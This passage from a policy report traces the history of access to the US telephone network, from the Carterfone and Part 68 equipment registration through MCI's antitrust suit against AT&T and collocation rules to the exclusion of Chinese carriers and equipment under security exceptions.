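Thomas Carter, a Texas inventor, sold a device that linked telephones to mobile radios without a wired connection to the telephone network. An operator at a radio base station placed an ordinary telephone handset in the device's cradle, and the device switched the radio between sending and receiving as the caller spoke. Carter sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, while AT&T warned customers that they could lose their service for using one. He brought an antitrust suit, and the court referred the question of whether AT&T's tariff was lawful to the FCC.

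The FCC's hearing examiner found the Carterfone harmless but would have kept the general ban on outside devices for fear of serious damage to the network. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) struck down the ban because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike. The FCC considered it irrelevant whether AT&T knew the Carterfone was harmless, since AT&T had barred the device without regard to its effects.

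AT&T had argued that a company responsible for the whole system must control every part of it. Otherwise, it said, nobody would know whose equipment had caused a fault, and outside suppliers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The commissioners replied that AT&T could still improve the network and revise its standards, and that owners of outside equipment would have to comply or disconnect. They also left telephone companies free to block devices that caused actual harm and to propose reasonable technical standards, which let AT&T write the next set of rules.

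### The protective connecting arrangement

AT&T's planning group thought technical standards for outside equipment were feasible, but by AT&T's account, the company rejected them partly because a monopolist that set and enforced standards for its own competitors might break antitrust law. It also worried that good equipment could do as much damage as bad equipment if it was installed incorrectly. From January 1969, AT&T required any outside device wired directly to the network to connect through AT&T's own hardware, called a protective connecting arrangement.

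The box usually coupled the customer's equipment to the line and sent the control signals that dial a number, show that a telephone is in use and allow correct billing. AT&T supplied, installed and maintained it at the customer's expense. The equipment connected to the box also had to meet published limits on the strength and frequency of its signals. A device that connected through sound, like the Carterfone, could use an AT&T telephone instead of the box.

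The monthly charge for the box was about $6, while renting a home telephone from AT&T cost about $1.25, so customers had little reason to buy a competitor's telephone. Litton, the equipment maker in the antitrust suit, claimed that the box raised its customers' costs by 18% to 35% on small office systems and by 8% to 20% on switchboards.

Rivals also complained that much of the box duplicated the dial or push buttons already in their own equipment, that requiring it suggested to buyers that the equipment was unsafe, and that AT&T could delay a competitor's sale by delivering the box late. The requirement also depended on ownership rather than design. Of two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard, only the one that bought it from the manufacturer, instead of leasing it through AT&T, needed a box. Asking the OECD secretariat's question about which parties a restriction affects would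 have revealed this difference immediately.

In *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC let the new terms take effect without approving them. The majority reasoned that *Carterfone* covered devices added to the telephone system, but that the telephone itself was part of the system. It sent the remaining disputes to informal technical conferences, although the federal government and the Secretary of Defense had asked for an investigation. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who had written the *Carterfone* decision, dissented. He pointed out that AT&T could now do business on its own terms until somebody forced a formal proceeding. Nearly nine years passed before customers could generally do without the box.

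### What the National Academy of Sciences found

The FCC commissioned a technical study from the National Academy of Sciences, whose fourteen-member panel included an AT&T executive and a vice president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. The panel's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), confirmed that uncontrolled connection would be harmful. The panel identified four kinds of harm and explained each in the chapter *Transmission and Protection Considerations*.

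| Harm | How a customer's device could cause it | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous voltage | A fault puts mains electricity on the telephone line | Repair workers, who handled the wires barehanded |
| Excessive signal power | The device transmits too strongly | Other callers, through noise, interference or lost service |
| Line imbalance | Poor design or a bad installation connects one of a line's two wires to the ground | Users of neighbouring lines, who hear other people's calls |
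| False control signals | The device sends tones that the network reads as instructions | Callers and the company, through cut-off calls and wrong bills |

The limits on signal power had a firm engineering basis. Long-distance equipment carried many calls together through shared amplifiers. Calls that were too weak were lost in background hiss, while calls that were too strong made the amplifiers distort them and mix them together. The best average was about 0.025 milliwatts per channel. Because callers take turns to speak and some channels are idle, each user could send 0.05 milliwatts while talking. Signals typically lost about a fifth of their power after the local exchange, so the limit there was about 0.06 milliwatts.

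The panel saw no reason for anyone to exceed the limit on a voice call, but a customer sending computer data could reduce errors by exceeding it, which would harm everyone else on the system. An imbalanced line could also go unnoticed, because the customer who caused it might still have seemingly normal service. In the terms of the earlier model, these customers would bear only a small share *s* of the harm, so a network with no rules would probably have suffered.

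The panel found two adequate safeguards: AT&T's box, and a properly authorised programme of technical standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. The FCC could use either or both, and the panel saw no technical reason why either would significantly restrict innovation. AT&T later described the report as supporting the box, but the Academy's letter to the FCC left the choice to economic and social judgement.

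The finding that most weakened AT&T's position was that the possible harms and the protections against them could be written down clearly enough for people with ordinary technical training to apply. AT&T could therefore remain responsible for the network without owning or installing the equipment. Frontier models are a harder case because nobody can reduce the dangerous uses of a general-purpose model to a short list of measurements, like the four electrical ones taken at a telephone wall socket.

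### Evidence that outside equipment did damage

AT&T still had to show that competitors' devices were doing damage. In 1973 it told the FCC that private lines between cities with at least one customer-owned device had at least 50% more trouble reports than lines with only telephone-company equipment. On ordinary lines the difference was more than 25%. It also reported that 8.5% of customers using their own data equipment on certain private lines exceeded the power limits.

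The last figure supports the Academy's worry about data users. The trouble reports are weaker evidence, because they counted faults without establishing their causes, and AT&T officials conceded that the studies proved nothing. Outside equipment on ordinary lines was also supposed to connect through AT&T's box or telephone, so any damage there would have been evidence of a problem with AT&T's safeguards as much as with the devices.

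State regulators ran their own investigation with data from AT&T. They studied 1,523 problem cases and concluded in April 1973 that customers' equipment had reduced the quality of service, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

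Some customers had used competitors' equipment without the box for years. The 1969 terms exempted certain systems of railways, pipeline and power companies, the armed forces and NASA from the rule on control signals. The FCC eventually relied on this kind of experience, noting that users had long connected such equipment with no demonstrated harm. AT&T did not prove any actual harm to the network from a competitor's equipment, either before the FCC or at the Litton trial.

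The FCC could also underestimate the risk from a device. In 1974 it took up the case of a Phonemate answering machine, assuming that a product powered by four batteries could not do damage. According to History of Computer Communications, the machine had a design fault and could cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T's general warning was therefore sound, but its remedy treated well-designed equipment as if it were faulty.

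AT&T's own papers suggest that its managers knew how weak the evidence was. In early 1968 an internal task force called a compulsory box a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and recommended technical standards for all equipment. A 1971 report described a "credibility gap", because the companies found it almost impossible to cite cases of harm. In 1972 an executive called the box the last hardware barrier between AT&T and unlimited competition.

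In 1973 AT&T's chairman, John deButts, nevertheless announced that the company would oppose certification. Litton left the market early the next year. In the antitrust suit that followed, AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products, thin staffing and a bribery scandal, and pointed out that several state regulators had also supported the box. The jury, which could read AT&T's memos, sided with Litton. It found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith and, after further deliberation, that it had also filed the 1968 terms in bad faith. Nine years after Litton left the market, the Second Circuit upheld damages of $92 million, which antitrust law trebled to about $277 million.

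### Registration replaces the box

In April 1975 the California Public Utilities Commission (1975) concluded that certifying customers' equipment would protect the network adequately. The FCC reached the same view late that year, and found that AT&T's terms had been unnecessarily restrictive and unjustly discriminatory. Its replacement, known as Part 68 after its place in the federal regulations, worked in four steps:

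1. The FCC published technical limits designed to prevent the four harms: dangerous voltage, excessive signal power, line imbalance and faulty control signals.
2. A manufacturer tested its product against those limits.
3. The manufacturer registered the complying product with the FCC.
4. Customers could then connect it directly to the network, with no box from AT&T.

The procedures and specifications filled 112 pages. Unregistered equipment still needed protective circuitry, but other manufacturers could now supply it. AT&T had to register its own products under the same rules. Customers had to notify the telephone company of what they connected. *Connection of Terminal Equipment to the Telephone Network* (Code of Federal Regulations, 1999) includes a separate rule for equipment that caused harm after connection.

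The FCC first left out office systems, then admitted those with built-in protective circuitry in 1976. In April 1978 it dropped the circuitry requirement for registered and properly installed systems.

AT&T and the states fought the change in court. North Carolina's regulator proposed to ban customers' equipment from any line that also carried local calls, which would have covered nearly every telephone. Nebraska's attorney general said that the FCC's rulings did not bind the state on local service. The states had a financial interest in the outcome because AT&T's equipment profits helped keep local rates low. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the FCC's authority over the states in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* in 1976, and upheld the registration programme itself in March 1977. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case.

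The rulings in *Hush-A-Phone* (1956) and *Carterfone* (1968) established that AT&T could not ban harmless devices, but AT&T still decided what counted as proof that a device was harmless. Registration under Part 68 ended the dispute by giving that decision to a regulator that did not sell telephones. Devices were then judged by their measured effect on the line rather than by who had made them.

The FCC later also stopped approving equipment itself. Under its *Common carrier services* rules, published in January 2001, manufacturers can get approval from a private certification body or declare for themselves that a product complies. An industry council publishes the technical limits. The FCC relied on the shared interest of manufacturers and telephone companies in keeping the network safe. That it was willing to step back after more than two decades of direct connection is indirect evidence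 that the damage AT&T predicted did not occur. It does not show that the limits were unnecessary, since the FCC still required equipment to meet them.

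## Interconnection with AT&T's network and the Defense Department's objection

A competitor that wanted to carry calls needed AT&T to connect its lines to the customers at both ends. MCI spent more than a decade fighting AT&T over those connections. Meanwhile the Justice Department sued to break AT&T up, and the Defense Department tried to stop the suit on security grounds.

### What MCI needed and what AT&T refused

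In 1963 MCI's predecessor asked the FCC for permission to run a long-distance service between Chicago and St Louis. It would relay calls by microwave radio towers and sell businesses private lines, which are circuits reserved for one customer. To connect its terminal in each city to customers' offices, MCI needed the local telephone company's wires.

AT&T opposed the application, but the FCC approved it in 1969 and opened specialised long-distance services to competition in 1971. In *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co*, the Seventh Circuit ruling that sets out the four-part test for essential facilities, Judge Cudahy (1983) calls the 1971 decision "hardly a model of clarity". The FCC had not defined the specialised services or AT&T's duties to the companies offering them.

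AT&T read the decision narrowly. It would connect lines that ran permanently between two fixed points, but it would not connect MCI to its local switches. MCI needed those switches to offer two services that large businesses wanted. One was the foreign exchange line, which gives a customer a local telephone number in a distant city. The other was a switched private network linking a company's offices.

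Negotiations over a national agreement began in September 1972 and made little progress in nine months. In August 1973, without telling MCI, AT&T decided to file its connection terms with 49 state commissions. An AT&T official noted that the "controversy would spread to 49 jurisdictions". In October the FCC rejected the state filings as unlawful, and the head of its telephone bureau confirmed in writing that MCI could offer both disputed services.

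A federal court ordered AT&T to make the connections on 31 December 1973, and AT&T complied. On 15 April 1974 an appeals court lifted the order because the same question was pending before the FCC. The next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice, although the FCC had warned that this would break the law. The FCC ruled for MCI a week later, and AT&T restored the connections within ten days.

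By then MCI had postponed 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its staff. Cudahy estimated that AT&T's bad-faith negotiations and state filings may have delayed MCI by a year and a half.

### AT&T's reasons and the jury's answer

AT&T's main defence was that it had believed in good faith that the FCC had not authorised MCI's switched services and that connecting them would be against the public interest. It also had a serious policy argument that long-distance profits kept local and rural service cheap, and that a competitor serving only the profitable routes would drain this subsidy, according to the Federal Judicial Center's history of the government's case, *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*. In September 1973 AT&T's chairman, deButts, told state regulators that he rejected competition in telephone service, as History of Computer Communications recounts.

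AT&T also gave an engineering reason for connecting MCI only at the customer's premises. It wanted a "clean interface", a boundary where each company could test its own equipment separately. But AT&T's own study had found that such connections caused "redundant local facilities, degraded service, higher costs to the customer". The customer's premises were also the only connection point where the switched services could not work.

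The 1980 trial was largely about whether AT&T had acted in good faith. MCI showed the jury AT&T documents that proposed "buying time" through "delaying tactics", and evidence that AT&T had always classified the disputed services as private lines, the term the FCC used in 1971. The jury found for MCI on ten of the fifteen charges it considered. The Seventh Circuit upheld seven of those findings, including the ones on bad-faith negotiation and the state filings.

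| MCI's complaint | AT&T's answer | The Seventh Circuit's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| No connection to local switches | The FCC had not authorised the services | Upheld liability |
| No connection outside boundaries that AT&T drew around each city | The boundaries were reasonable | Upheld liability |
| Disconnection of customers in April 1974 | AT&T's filed tariffs required it | Upheld liability, because AT&T wrote the tariffs and could have proposed changes |
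| Unsuitable equipment and procedures | MCI had accepted them | Upheld liability |
| No connection to AT&T's own long-distance lines | MCI could build its own | Reversed the jury |

The last ruling limits the access duty. MCI could not duplicate AT&T's local wires, but its business was building long-distance lines, so it had no antitrust claim to AT&T's long-distance lines while it built its own. A developer that asks for access to a rival's model while training a competing one would face the same objection.

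The jury awarded $600 million, or $1.8 billion after trebling. The Seventh Circuit set the award aside because MCI's estimate of lost profits assumed that all 22 of its original charges were sound. The estimate gave no way to separate losses caused by AT&T's unlawful acts from losses caused by lawful price competition.

At the second trial MCI asked for $5.8 billion. In May 1985 the jury awarded it $37.7 million, which trebled to $113.1 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MCI's Damage Award Only $37.7 Million in AT&T Antitrust Case*. That was about 6% of the first award. AT&T owed less than a third of it, because the agreement that broke up the company had spread the liability over its former local companies. The penalty came eleven years after the disconnections and was probably too small to deter a company of AT&T's size from delaying a competitor.

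Southern Pacific Communications, another new long-distance carrier, also sued AT&T under antitrust law, but a judge sitting without a jury ruled for AT&T. An appeals court affirmed the decision, as Judge Swygert records in a later opinion, so access seekers with similar grievances could get different results.

### What the Defense Department feared

The Justice Department filed its own suit against AT&T in November 1974, alleging that the company had monopolised telephone service and equipment. It sought to separate the local companies and the manufacturing arm, Western Electric, from the rest of AT&T. According to Hagley's *Taking on AT&T*, MCI's case served as a model for the government's. The trial opened before Judge Harold Greene in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president.

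In February the new Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the Attorney General that control of the country's strategic weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network. He urged the Justice Department not to accept any breakup that would disrupt it. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a book by an army communications officer, reproduces the correspondence. In April Weinberger's deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked for the case to be dismissed.

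In a study completed that June, the Defense Department said it feared losing the one company that planned the whole system, set its standards and could reroute or repair a circuit from end to end in an emergency. It did not expect hostile outsiders to get into the network. The department argued that separate companies would have little reason to plan together and that no contract could restore the lost speed of response. It predicted a "serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" because network planning would eventually almost cease.

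The Defense Department did depend on AT&T. Judged by the OECD secretariat's questions, it identified a precise risk and gave a plausible account of how keeping AT&T whole would reduce it. But its remedy, dismissing the case, was much broader than the risk, because it would have left AT&T free to exclude competitors from equipment and long-distance markets in ways that had no bearing on military communications.

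The evidence behind the study was also weak. In *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* in August 1981, Greene examined how the Defense Department had produced it. The technical portions came almost entirely from AT&T, which had supplied a box of materials and its opinions on various breakup plans. Nobody at the agency responsible seemed to have the skills to check the data, and the only official who claimed to have them was a lawyer. AT&T was the only private company invited to comment on the draft, and it received the finished study about a week before the Justice Department, which was suing AT&T.

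Greene admitted the study as evidence because the Defense Department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. He did not fault AT&T for answering the department's questions.

The department had made a similar argument during the government's 1949 antitrust suit to separate Western Electric from AT&T. In 1953 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson wrote to the Attorney General that the separation would harm vital national interests. AT&T had prepared the letter, according to Greene's opinion on the settlement of the later suit, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1982). The 1956 settlement of the earlier suit left Western Electric with AT&T.

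The Defense Department got planning and emergency repair from AT&T that it would otherwise have had to organise and staff itself, while telephone customers and excluded competitors bore the costs of the monopoly. The government's own gain from a refusal, *M* in the earlier model, therefore included the money and effort that the department saved. The military's dependence on AT&T does not prove that its warning was insincere.

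### The Justice Department's reply

Commerce Department officials also opposed the suit, but for different reasons, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Secretary Malcolm Baldrige thought Congress should set telecommunications policy, and his officials wanted an intact AT&T to compete with Japan and reduce the trade deficit. A task force of several Cabinet departments, including Defense and Commerce but not Justice, recommended that Reagan order the case dropped.

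The decision fell to William Baxter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, because his two superiors had recused themselves, according to History of Computer Communications' *The AT&T Settlement*. Baxter said he would take the military's concern seriously but did "not intend to fold up my tent and go away". He thought a court could order a breakup and still protect defence communications. He pursued the case because AT&T could use steady profits from regulated local service to undercut competitors elsewhere.

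In September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, finding that the government's evidence so far showed antitrust violations and that AT&T had to rebut it. The two sides announced a settlement on 8 January 1982. AT&T would give up its 22 local companies, about three-quarters of its assets, and keep long distance, Western Electric and its research laboratories. The settlement also freed AT&T from the 1956 ban on entering the computer business.

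### One sentence for national security

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Modification of Final Judgment* (1982), the decree that put the settlement into effect, deals with defence directly in one sentence. It required the local companies to provide, through a centralised organisation, a single point of contact for coordinating them on national security and emergency preparedness. The decree also let them share a central body for engineering, and it required AT&T to give them priority research, manufacturing and support until September 1987. The local companies, in turn, had to give every long-distance carrier connections equal in type, quality and price to AT&T's.

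In April 1982 the Defense Department objected that the point of contact had no guaranteed resources or authority, and that the decree did not define an emergency. It expected the government to need more staff and money to do work that AT&T had done. Bolling reports that the Justice Department covered these objections in about a third of a page in a 142-page response. The Justice Department declined to discuss them publicly because the Defense Department was part of the plaintiff, the United States, but it promised to work with Defense on implementation.

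Greene took more interest and called three of the objections legitimate: the lack of committed resources, the uncertain funding, and the doubt about whether the contact point could make the local companies help one another in a crisis. He left the sentence as it was but kept the authority to approve AT&T's reorganisation plan, so he could deal with the objections when he reviewed it.

The local companies left AT&T on 1 January 1984, grouped into seven regional firms. These firms met the requirement through a jointly owned company, Bell Communications Research. The government also opened a coordinating centre where its staff worked with staff from competing carriers on emergency requests.

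Some of the Defense Department's predictions came true. By 1987 it had no single company to manage a circuit from end to end, and its long-distance purchases often attracted little competition, so ordering service had become harder. But the "lethal" collapse of joint planning it had predicted did not happen, and the separate companies continued to run a national network. Unified management did not guarantee reliability either. In January 1990 a software fault spread through the switches of AT&T's own long-distance network and blocked about half its calls for nine hours.

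This evidence cannot settle how a unified AT&T would have performed in a war or a major disaster, since the country never faced the kind of attack Weinberger feared. It suggests that the government could buy much of the coordination it wanted without preserving the monopoly, although at some cost. Bolling's book, written before the breakup, blamed the coming change for endangering command and control. Yet the general who wrote its foreword thought the competitive market might eventually make strategic communications better than ever.

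### Writing the security exception into the 1996 Act

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 extended competition to local networks. Section 251 requires an incumbent, the established local telephone company, to connect rivals at any technically feasible point, with service at least equal to what it provides to itself. The incumbent must also let rivals install their equipment in its buildings, usually the exchanges where customers' lines meet, an arrangement called collocation. Two years earlier the D.C. Circuit had ruled that the FCC lacked the authority to order physical collocation, so Congress put the duty in the statute.

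The duty covers equipment "necessary" for connecting to the incumbent's network or using parts of it. An incumbent can refuse physical space only if it shows the state's telephone regulator that collocation is technically impractical or that there is no room. It must then offer virtual collocation, in which it typically installs and maintains the rival's equipment itself.

An incumbent might also argue that a connection would endanger the network. The FCC addressed this argument in section 51.5 of its rules, which defines "technically feasible". To refuse on this ground, the incumbent must prove to the state regulator, by clear and convincing evidence, that the connection would cause "specific and significant adverse network reliability impacts". A request is not infeasible merely because the incumbent would have to modify its own equipment. Another rule treats a successful connection at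 one point as substantial evidence that a similar connection will work elsewhere, so a competitor refused by one incumbent can cite a similar connection that another has allowed.

AT&T's 1973 trouble reports about customers' devices would probably have failed this test. So would the firm in the earlier example that exaggerates the risk of serving a rival, since it would need strong evidence of a mostly invented danger. But a real danger may also be hard to prove before an incident happens. That is tolerable in a telephone exchange, where an engineer can disconnect faulty equipment, but less so where nobody can revoke access.

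Physical security caused a separate dispute. Many incumbents put rivals' equipment in locked cages, which took up space and added expense and delay, and some insisted on escorting rivals' technicians. In 1999 the FCC required incumbents to offer collocation without cages. Under section 51.323 of its rules, an incumbent's security measures must be reasonable and no stricter than those it applies to its own employees or authorised contractors. It may install cameras, require electronic badges and require rivals' technicians to complete training equivalent to that of its own workers. It must give those technicians access at all hours without an escort, and it can charge rivals only the cost of the least expensive effective security option.

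Similarly, an incumbent cannot reject a rival's equipment for failing a safety standard stricter than the one it applies to its own. If it refuses on safety grounds, it has five business days to give the rival a list of its own equipment in the building and an affidavit that all of it meets the standard.

The incumbents challenged the 1999 rules in *GTE Service Corp. v. FCC* (2000). The D.C. Circuit upheld collocation without cages but rejected a rule letting rivals install any equipment that was "used or useful" for connection, which it considered much broader than the statute's word "necessary". It also struck down a requirement that incumbents let rivals connect their equipment directly to one another's inside the building.

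The FCC had also let rivals choose any unused space in an incumbent's building for their equipment, and had stopped incumbents from requiring a separate room or entrance. The court saw no good explanation for giving this choice to the rival instead of the building's owner. Incumbents could now separate their rivals, but they could also use separation to give them worse space at a higher price.

In 2001 the FCC let incumbents assign the space for competitors' equipment, but set conditions on keeping that equipment separate from their own. An incumbent must have a legitimate security concern, or an operational constraint unrelated to competition, and must separate its affiliates' equipment too. The separate space must be technically comparable, available as quickly and not materially more expensive. The D.C. Circuit upheld the revised rules in *Verizon Telephone Companies v. FCC* (2002).

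Equal treatment is easy for a regulator to check, because it can look at what the incumbent requires of its own technicians without estimating the probability of sabotage. But an incumbent may have good reason to trust its employees more than a competitor's, since it hires them and can dismiss them. The FCC's rule allows for this only by permitting monitoring and, under the conditions above, separation.

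None of these rules stops an incumbent from serving rivals slowly. Verizon's failure to fill rivals' orders in New York, the conduct behind *Trinko*, involved no security claim. Regulators responded by fining Verizon and requiring it to pay competitors and report regularly on its performance.

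## The exclusion of Chinese carriers and equipment from telecom networks

AT&T warned that other companies' equipment and lines would damage its network. When Chinese telecom companies wanted to operate in the United States, American officials worried mainly that the Chinese government could order the companies to spy or cut off service, however well their equipment worked. Testing a telephone or switch cannot rule out a future order. International trade law already contained a relevant access duty and security exception.

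### The WTO's access duty and its exceptions

The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) *Reference Paper* (1996) contains rules on basic telecommunications that members could add to their commitments on trade in services. Some 63 of the 69 governments that made commitments under the WTO telecom agreement accepted the paper in whole or in part, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Its definition of essential facilities resembles the MCI test, except that it also covers facilities controlled by a few suppliers together.

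A supplier that dominates a market through such facilities or its position owes other carriers much the same connections as an American incumbent does under the 1996 Act. It must provide them promptly, without discrimination and at rates that reflect its costs. An independent body must settle disputes. Regulators that refuse a licence must give the applicant their reasons on request, and governments must allocate scarce resources, including telephone numbers, objectively and without discrimination.

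The Reference Paper has no security exception of its own. It falls under the exceptions in the General Agreement on Trade in Services, the WTO's treaty on services. Article XIV permits measures to protect public order, privacy or safety or to prevent fraud, but not if they discriminate arbitrarily or are a "disguised restriction on trade in services". Article XIV bis, the security exception, has no such condition. It lets a government take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, provided that the action concerns military supplies or nuclear materials or is taken during a war or "other emergency in international relations". A ban on foreign carriers would normally have to meet the last condition.

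The words "which it considers" could mean that a government alone decides whether its action qualifies for the security exception. A WTO panel first ruled on this reading in 2019, in a dispute about road and rail transport.

### How far a state may judge its own security

The WTO's treaty on goods has an almost identical exception. Russia invoked it to defend restrictions on Ukrainian road and rail cargo that crossed Russia on its way to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Russia argued that the WTO panel had no power to review its decision, as did the United States, which was not a party to the dispute. In *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel held that it could review part of the decision and left the rest to the government, then ruled for Russia.

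| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Was there a war or other emergency? | The panel, as a matter of fact |
| Which essential security interests were at stake? | The government, in good faith and with an explanation |
| Could the measure protect those interests? | The panel, which asks only whether the connection is plausible |
| Was the measure necessary? | The government |

The panel described an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political or economic differences alone are not enough. A government cannot relabel ordinary trade interests as security interests, and the further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the government must explain what it is protecting. Russia had explained very little, but the panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the United Nations General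 Assembly had recognised an armed conflict between the two countries.

The panel did not ask whether a milder measure would have worked, so its approach does not address the OECD secretariat's question about restrictions broader than necessary. To defend a ban on Chinese carriers before such a panel, the United States would first have to show that its relations with China amounted to an emergency, which could be difficult in peacetime. If it succeeded, the ban would probably pass, since excluding a state-owned carrier plausibly protects against espionage.

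The United States rejects this kind of review. In December 2022 other WTO panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium that Washington had defended on security grounds. The US trade representative's office replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's response to security threats (USTR 2022). Third World Network reported that China, one of the complainants, called the tariffs protectionism in the name of national security. The United States then appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because Washington had blocked new appointments, so the rulings were put on hold indefinitely (Wiley, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports*).

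In December 2025, USTR (2025) argued that only a government can judge what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it must do to protect them. In March, the United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026) asked WTO members to adopt this as the binding interpretation of the security exceptions. A panel would then only record that a government had invoked them. The WTO's ministerial conference later that month achieved relatively little, according to Policy Interns (2026).

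The best American argument against review is that it is futile, because no government would drop a measure it considers vital just because a trade panel ordered it to. But a government could keep its measure and compensate the countries it harms. The Biden administration suggested something like this in December 2024. A country harmed by a security measure could bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks compensation for lost trade benefits without alleging that anyone broke the rules. A government that sincerely feared an attack would presumably pay, while one that mainly wanted to protect an industry would gain less by invoking security. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports this remedy, which the security passage of its March proposal does not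 mention.

### Licences for Chinese carriers

A carrier needs the FCC's authorisation under section 214 of the Communications Act to provide interstate or international service. China Mobile applied in September 2011 and waited nearly eight years for a decision. In July 2018 government agencies recommended refusing the application because Chinese ownership made the company "subject to exploitation, influence, and control by the Chinese government", and the FCC refused it on that basis in 2019, as the D.C. Circuit (2023) recounts in a later case.

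China Telecom's case shows more about the evidence, because its parent had held an authorisation since 2001. In April 2020 several agencies, including the Justice Department, asked the FCC to revoke the American subsidiary's authorisations. The FCC did so in November 2021. In the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022), the judges upheld the revocation. The public evidence covered three matters:

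- **Control.** The Chinese state ultimately owned the company. Its parent had set up Communist Party organisations to advise the board, and a 2017 Chinese law required telecom companies to cooperate with state cybersecurity inspections.
- **Capability.** China Telecom could see customers' call records, monitor unencrypted traffic and reroute American communications through China.
- **Conduct.** In 2007 the company had promised to take all practicable measures to protect American records. It stored some abroad between May 2013 and June 2014 and told the government only in 2016. In March 2021 foreign affiliates could still reach American records. It had also failed to notify the agencies of two FCC applications.

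In court, China Telecom did not dispute the facts about its ownership or capabilities, but argued that the fear of cyberattacks was "mere speculation". The judges answered that the FCC did not have to wait for a risk to materialise, and pointed to criminal charges against Chinese intelligence officers, hackers and a different state-owned company. None of those charges was against China Telecom. Many carriers could do what the FCC feared, so the case depended on who controlled China Telecom and on its broken promises. The judges held that either ground was enough.

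The government also had secret evidence from surveillance, which the FCC said supported its decision but was not necessary to it. China Telecom asked to see the evidence, and a district court refused. In a companion case, *USA v. China Telecom (Americas) Corporation* (2022), the D.C. Circuit set that ruling aside as moot. The judges gave the evidence no weight in deciding whether the revocation was justified, but they read it privately to check whether anything in it might help the company, and found nothing.

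China Telecom received detailed reasons and answered them in briefs of 72 and 62 pages, and the FCC took public comments. But the company got no access to the government's files, no live hearing and no independent adjudicator, since the commissioners decided the case themselves. It also had no realistic way to satisfy the FCC. The FCC had asked whether measures short of revocation would work, but the company appeared to concede that it could not comply, because the objection arose from a change in American policy towards China.

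The Ninth Circuit's *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC* (2024) upheld a similar revocation, with one judge dissenting. The FCC had found that China Unicom "failed to dispel" its security concerns. Under the FCC's rules for local telephone companies, by contrast, the burden of proof is on the company that refuses a connection. One reason for the difference is that engineers can usually detect a faulty connection, but a carrier that copies calls for an intelligence service may leave no trace. Still, a company can hardly win if it has to disprove what its government might order in future.

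The Chinese carriers kept some business in the United States after losing their authorisations, because some internet and data-centre services do not require one. In 2026 the FCC proposed banning American carriers from interconnecting with the major Chinese operators. China Unicom's American subsidiary objected that this would "fundamentally fracture" a critical part of the global network, and a large American telecom trade group also filed objections, according to *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters.

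On 19 November the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to American telephone numbers, as Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. The official ground was national security and the practical purpose was to stop scam robocalls, according to AsiaOne's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the ban violated non-discrimination and fair competition, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *China Urges US to Revoke Proposed Telecom Restrictions* (2026). The ministry also accused the FCC of pushing the two countries' telecom sectors apart, according to The News International's *China has come forward to voice their concerns after FCC's telecom ban* (2026).

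The ministry has a legal argument, since the Reference Paper explicitly mentions numbers. If the United States justified its action as fraud prevention, which falls under Article XIV, it would have to show that it was not arbitrarily singling out Chinese companies among the many that carry scam calls. It would not have to show this under the security exception.

### The list of banned equipment and the removal programme

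American law excludes equipment through a simpler process than it uses for carriers. The Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2020 requires the FCC to publish a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. Congress or a national security agency decides which equipment poses that risk, and the FCC adds it to the list. The first list, published in March 2021, covered equipment from Huawei, the world's largest maker of network equipment and a major owner of telecom patents, along with ZTE and three Chinese makers of radios and cameras.

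At first the list only stopped carriers from spending federal subsidies on these products. In November 2022 the FCC also stopped authorising new equipment from the listed companies, which kept new models off the American market. Unlike the registration programme for telephones, the list covers equipment largely on the basis of who makes it. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban on Hikvision and Dahua cameras for use in critical infrastructure, but found that the FCC had defined "critical infrastructure" too broadly.

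In October 2026 the FCC voted to block Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the American market (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). This excludes Chinese companies from testing products as well as from making them.

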